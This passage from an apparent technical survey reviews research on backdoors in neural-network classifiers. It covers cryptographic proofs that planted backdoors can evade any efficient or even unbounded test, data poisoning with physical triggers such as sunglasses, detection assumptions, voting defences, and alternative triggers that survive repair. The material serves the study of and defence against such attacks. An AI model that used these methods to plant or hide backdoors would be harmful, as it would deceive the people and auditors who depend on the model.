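The true figure is unknown, but there are reasons to think it is low. The older detectors missed most of the real objects and sounds they were tested on, and the newer ones have had little or no testing on them. The searches of public repositories relied on detectors developed largely for polygons and phrases, and couldn't cover private models, such as those inside cars and door-entry systems. Even a visible failure may go unreported, because investigators may blame poor training data.

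The lack of reports is stronger evidence against backdoors with common triggers than against those with rare ones. If hats unlocked a widely used face-recognition system, users would probably have noticed. A rarer trigger, such as one particular room, could go unnoticed for years. But attackers also have simpler options, and someone who can get malware into a popular repository may not need to train a backdoor into a network.

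## What theory says about detecting backdoors

The strongest proofs that a backdoor can escape detection assume that the attacker controls training and can edit the input exactly. A less formal argument about natural features is more relevant to environmental triggers such as sunglasses and hats.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside firm to train a program for approving loans. The firm could secretly sell customers a way to get any loan approved by changing the last few digits of the amount they request. The bank can measure the program's accuracy on its own records, but those records are very unlikely to contain the right digits.

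In their definition, honest training produces a classifier $h$ with two possible answers. A dishonest trainer produces a different classifier, $\tilde h$, and a secret key. With the key, the trainer can turn any input into a nearby one that gets the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if $h$ and $\tilde h$ are computationally indistinguishable, which means that every efficient test $A$ satisfies

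$$\big|P(A(h)=1)-P(A(\tilde h)=1)\big|\le \text{negl}(n).$$

Here $A$ outputs 1 to raise an alarm, and $n$ measures the size of the problem. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. The right-hand side is negligible, meaning it shrinks faster than $1/n^k$ for every fixed $k$. If an efficient test flags 10% of clean models, it must therefore flag almost exactly 10% of backdoored ones.

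A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient test can tell the backdoored network from a clean one by sending inputs and reading the answers. White-box undetectability is much stronger, because the backdoor must stay hidden even from testers who have the complete network, including its weights.

Goldwasser and colleagues use digital signatures to achieve black-box undetectability for any classifier. A signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures, and nobody can feasibly forge a signature without the secret key. The trainer adds a signature checker to the classifier and treats part of every input as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the classifier's answer. The original and backdoored models therefore differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so if forgery is infeasible, a tester without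 the secret key can't feasibly find such an input.

The proof doesn't show that the signature checker is hidden from someone who inspects the network. Gu and colleagues had ruled out this kind of extra part in 2017 because a customer would notice it. Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, built a version for image classifiers that stores the message and signature in the lowest bits of chosen pixels. A separate program extracts them and, if the signature is valid, changes the network's answer.

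### Hiding a key in random numbers

For white-box undetectability, Goldwasser and colleagues use a simpler type of network, whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. Its answer is the sign of

$$\sum_{i} w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big),$$

where each $g_i$ is a list of random weights, $\langle g_i,x\rangle$ is the sum of their products with the input values, and $b_i$ is a random shift. Training sets only the weights $w_i$.

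The dishonest trainer draws the $g_i$ from a slightly different distribution, so that adding the secret key to $x$ shifts every cosine by about half a cycle and reverses its sign. For example, if three cosines are 0.8, −0.3 and 0.5, with weights 1, 2 and 1, the weighted sum is 0.7 and the answer is positive. Adding the key changes the sum to −0.7, so the answer becomes negative. The same happens with any other input.

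To find this backdoor, a tester would have to distinguish the altered random numbers from ordinary ones. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any efficient way of doing so would also solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers rely on the difficulty of these problems to protect data against quantum computers. If these problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, neither Spectral Signatures nor any future efficient method can find the backdoor.

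The result has limits even within its own setting. The network has only one hidden layer, and the proof doesn't show that the backdoor would survive further training of all the weights. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can obtain the key by subtracting one from the other. The backdoor may not give the trainer much extra power, because someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides, as Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*.

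### Backdoors that no test can find

Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger kind of undetectability that holds even against testers with unlimited computing power. Their networks can have many layers but must meet three conditions. The first layer must multiply the input by a fixed random matrix $A$ that turns $n$ numbers into $m$ numbers, where $m$ is much smaller than $n$. The later layers together must not stretch or shrink the differences between their inputs too much. The network's inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range, such as brightness levels.

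This backdoor makes two different inputs give nearly the same output, whereas most backdoors make similar inputs give different ones. The trainer chooses a secret list $z$ of $n$ entries, each 1 or −1, and then draws a random matrix for which $Az$ is almost zero. If $g$ stands for the later layers,

$$g\big(A(x+z)\big)=g(Ax+Az)\approx g(Ax).$$

For example, if a single row of $A$ is $(0.7,\,-1.2,\,0.5)$ and $z=(1,1,1)$, the input $(5,3,2)$ gives $3.5-3.6+1=0.9$. Adding $z$ changes the input to $(6,4,3)$, which gives $4.2-4.8+1.5=0.9$. The later layers receive the same number for both inputs, so they produce the same output. An attacker might use such a pair to make a system treat two different records as the same.

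Choosing $z$ before the matrix slightly changes which matrices are likely. If $N(A)$ is the number of lists that would work as $z$ for a matrix, a matrix with twice as many becomes twice as likely. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that $N(A)$ is nearly the same for most matrices. They measure the resulting change by

$$D_2=\ln\frac{\mathbb E[N(A)^2]}{\mathbb E[N(A)]^2},$$

where the averages are over ordinary random matrices. If $N(A)$ typically varied by 10% around its average, the fraction would be 1.01 and $D_2$ about 0.01. A standard inequality then limits the difference between a test's alarm rates on clean and backdoored matrices to $\sqrt{0.01/2}\approx 7$ percentage points, however clever the test.

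The backdoor slightly lowers the sum of the squared weights in the matrix, because each row has to nearly cancel $z$. With $m=100$ and $n=10{,}000$, the sum is normally about 1,000,000, with a standard deviation of 1,414, and the backdoor lowers it by about 100. If half the models had backdoors, a test based on this sum would be right about 51% of the time. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that, apart from constant and logarithmic factors, no test can do better.

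Clean networks of this type also contain pairs of inputs with nearly identical outputs. Under the same kind of assumption about lattices, nobody can find such pairs efficiently, but the dishonest trainer knows one for every input. Clean and backdoored networks therefore differ mostly in what the trainer knows, which inspecting the weights cannot reveal.

### Why these proofs don't cover cameras

The triggers in these proofs are precise numerical changes. Bogdanov and colleagues' trigger moves every input value up or down by exactly one step. In a photograph with 256 brightness levels, ordinary camera noise could easily destroy that pattern. Retaking or compressing one of Ngo and colleagues' pictures would probably destroy the signature in its lowest bits.

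Goldwasser and colleagues suggest making the signature more robust with error-correcting codes, which allow a reader to recover a message despite some damage. An attacker might then print the signature as a square barcode and show it to a camera. A tester who could only query the model would still have to forge a signature, whereas a tester can try a sunglasses trigger by putting on a pair. However, a guard would probably notice someone wearing a barcode, and none of these studies tested such a trigger.

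The proofs also don't explain why detectors missed the backdoors that Wenger and colleagues planted by poisoning photographs. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that poisoning would usually leave traces, citing Spectral Signatures. The dishonest trainer in their proofs uses clean data and tampers only with the random numbers. The bank could prevent this tampering by supplying the random numbers itself and requiring a mathematical proof that the firm followed the agreed procedure. This wouldn't protect against poisoned photographs, because honest training on them still produces a backdoor.

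Another remedy works without finding the backdoor. The user runs the model on many slightly noisy copies of an input and averages the answers, so that a small change to the input can't alter the result much. The user has to know roughly how large the attacker's change can be, and more noise makes the answers less accurate.

Real objects are a problem for this method because they change the input a great deal. In an image made of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, a pattern that changes each number by 0.01 moves the image a distance of $0.01\sqrt{3072}\approx0.55$. Sunglasses that change a tenth of the numbers by 0.5 move it by $0.5\sqrt{307}\approx8.8$, about 16 times as far. Noise strong enough to cover that distance would probably make the face unrecognisable.

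### A planted rule or an ordinary one

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that a trigger can be indistinguishable from a feature that belongs in the data. They added computer-generated hats to pictures of cats in ImageNet and kept the correct labels. A network trained on these pictures tended to classify other things as cats when a hat was added to them. A similar effect can occur without an attacker. Adding a tennis ball to an ordinary ImageNet picture can make a normally trained network classify the picture as "tennis ball". They support their claim with examples like these but do not prove it.

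Suppose a dataset contains 40 photographs of each of ten people. Ten of Anna's photographs show her in sunglasses, and nobody else wears them. Anna may like sunglasses, or an attacker may have supplied those ten photographs, all genuine and correctly labelled, so that the network would link sunglasses with her name. The photographs alone can't show which explanation is true.

The files are the same either way, so a detector that examines the data has nothing to distinguish the two cases. The same training procedure would also produce the same range of networks. Whatever the detector does,

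$$P(\text{alarm}\mid\text{attack})=P(\text{alarm}\mid\text{no attack}).$$

If it caught 90% of such attacks, it would also wrongly flag 90% of such innocent datasets. More computing power would not help.

Now suppose the ten photographs show other people in sunglasses, labeled as Anna. Someone who knows her could spot the wrong faces, and so could a program trained on other photographs of her. But they would be using knowledge from outside the dataset, including that the right name depends on a person's face and not their eyewear. Without some such assumption, a program can't determine that the sunglasses are the misleading part.

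This argument applies to physical triggers, but it depends on whether the trigger could plausibly occur in ordinary data. Sunglasses in a hundred photographs need no explanation, but a yellow square in exactly the same corner of each one would. A computer-generated hat raises the same difficulty as a real one, because the difficulty comes from the trigger's natural appearance rather than its physical origin. A room's echo in speech recordings would also raise it.

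### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption that makes detection possible. They treat a feature as a yes-or-no property of an input, such as "contains cat ears", and measure how much the network learns from each additional example that has it. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the average output on examples with feature $\phi$ after training on exactly $k$ other examples with that feature. A higher output means that the network favours the label in the dataset more strongly. The feature's strength is

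$$s_\phi(k)=g_\phi(k+1)-g_\phi(k).$$

If one more picture of a rare dog breed raises the average output from 1.0 to 1.3, the strength is 0.3. If one more picture with grass raises it from 2.00 to 2.01, the strength is only 0.01.

"Rethinking Backdoor Attacks" assumes that the trigger is stronger, by some margin, than every other feature that appears in the same number of training examples. It also assumes that the network's output can be predicted by a sum to which each training example contributes a fixed positive or negative amount. If the margin is large compared with the error of this prediction, the paper proves that the poisoned examples are the unique solution to an optimisation problem. Its program searches for approximate solutions, because solving the problem exactly would take too long and the defender doesn't know how many examples are poisoned.

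To estimate each example's influence, they trained 100,000 networks for each experiment, most of them on random halves of CIFAR-10. They tested eight attacks with digital triggers, some with wrong labels and some with correct ones. After they removed the most suspicious pictures and retrained, accuracy on triggered pictures was within one percentage point of accuracy on clean pictures for every attack. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points. Activation Clustering left most of the backdoors almost intact.

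The assumption failed in one case, when 5% of the dataset was poisoned. A random half of the data still contained about 1,250 triggered pictures, so adding one more made no difference to the network, and the trigger's measured strength was almost zero. Khaddaj and colleagues fixed this by training on 30% of the data at a time, which made the trigger's strength measurable again.

### Would a real object meet the assumption?

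The assumption places no conditions on a trigger's size, appearance or origin. An effective trigger has to raise the network's output, and the fewer poisoned examples there are, the more each must contribute to that increase. If the output has to rise by 10 units, 50 examples must contribute an average of 0.2 each, while 2,500 need to contribute an average of only 0.004.

Real sunglasses would probably meet the assumption at low poisoning rates. Dao and colleagues made them work as a trigger with a few dozen mislabelled photographs, so each photograph must have had a large effect. Jeans and chairs are less likely to meet it, because they were unreliable triggers even at a high poisoning rate. In the main face experiments of Wenger and colleagues, most of the target's photographs were already poisoned, so one more poisoned photograph may have had little effect, whether it showed a real object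 or a digital square.

A natural feature could also be stronger than the trigger. The program might then remove all the pictures of a rare dog breed and leave the backdoor in place. Khaddaj and colleagues reply that such a feature would itself make a better trigger, so a defence has no reason to prefer the planted one. This is reasonable if the aim is to find every rule an attacker could exploit, but it doesn't help much in investigating whether an attack took place, and the network may need the removed pictures. In the example with Anna, the program might find the sunglasses, but it couldn't determine why they were there. Khaddaj and colleagues tested their detector on standard digital attacks, not on the hats.

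### Guarantees that don't depend on the trigger

Some defences limit the effect of poisoned data without having to identify it. One method by Levine and Feizi, described by Khaddaj and colleagues, divides the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and takes a vote among the models. Suppose that, without any poisoning, 35 of 50 models would identify a person correctly and 15 would name the attacker's target. Nine poisoned photographs can affect at most nine models, because each photograph is used to train only one. The correct name would still win by at least 26 votes to 24.

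This guarantee holds for triggers such as sunglasses and room echoes as well as for pixel patterns. But each model is trained on only a small part of the data, which lowers accuracy, and the guarantee covers only a small number of poisoned examples, so it would not apply if a quarter of the training data were poisoned.

*Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) relates detecting triggers to how easily a program can learn a function from examples. The paper studies a game in which an attacker changes a function's output on a trigger and almost nowhere else. A defender receives the function and one input, and must decide whether that input is the trigger. The attacker's method has to work for a randomly chosen trigger.

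If a possibly backdoored function belongs to a class that an algorithm can learn efficiently, the defender can run it on many random inputs and train a fresh copy on the outputs. These inputs will almost certainly not include the trigger, so the copy won't learn the backdoor. If the copy and the original disagree about a live input, that input is suspicious. For some classes, such as small decision trees, detection is easier than learning. But for general programs of moderate size, there is provably no efficient defence if certain cryptographic assumptions hold.

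An attacker who chooses sunglasses as the trigger breaks the conditions of this game, because the choice isn't random and sunglasses are common. If 5% of 1,000 random photographs show sunglasses, about 50 of the answers will come from the backdoor, and the copy will probably learn it too. The echo of one particular room is much rarer, so the copy wouldn't learn that backdoor. However, the copy's answer might differ from the original's only because its training data contained no such echo, and the defender could mistake that difference for evidence of an attack.

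### Triggers that nobody planted

Some defences reconstruct a trigger and train the network to ignore it. Abad and colleagues argue that this leaves the backdoor in place, because other changes to the input can activate it. A network compresses a picture into a much shorter list of activations, so many different pictures can produce similar activations. They claim to prove that alternative triggers must exist, but their argument depends on assumptions about how the trigger shifts the activations.

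To find alternative triggers, they average the network's activations on clean pictures and on the same pictures with the original trigger. The difference between the averages gives a direction $d$. For each picture, a program then searches for a small change that maximises

$$-\ell\big(f(x),y_t\big)+\beta\,\langle\varphi(x),d\rangle,$$

where $\ell$ is the loss for the target label, $\varphi(x)$ holds the activations, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the search follows the direction $d$.

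Abad and colleagues tested whether alternative triggers still worked on CIFAR-10 networks after two kinds of repair. BAN, which fine-tunes the network while disturbing its neurons, cut the success rate of the original triggers to 9–21%, but the alternatives still worked 74–87% of the time. NAD, which uses a clean network as a guide, cut the original triggers to 8–10%, but the alternatives still worked 63–85% of the time. When the researchers instead trained a network to ignore a set of alternative triggers, their trigger-finding program usually found new ones.

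These figures don't establish that the alternative triggers use the backdoor. Adversarial examples can often make a clean network output a chosen label too, and Abad and colleagues don't report how often their search succeeds on clean networks. An ordinary adversarial attack that didn't use the direction $d$ was almost as successful on most of their backdoored CIFAR-10 networks. A trigger that follows $d$ is weak evidence of a backdoor, since features of real frogs could also push the activations towards "frog". Running the same search on clean networks would show how much of the success is due to the backdoor.

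The face experiments, in which hats and headbands also activated the bandana backdoor, are better evidence for physical triggers. These alternative triggers are everyday objects, and an attacker can use them without knowing the network's weights. If a defender discovers the bandana and retrains the network on correctly labelled photographs of people wearing it, the hats may still activate the backdoor. The defender therefore needs to test the repair with similar objects, or with similar rooms if the backdoor is tied to a room.

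Abad and colleagues also see an advantage for defenders, who can detect a backdoor by finding any trigger that works, even if it isn't the original. This helps only if clean models don't have similar triggers, but *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* reports that such triggers, called natural trojans, are common.
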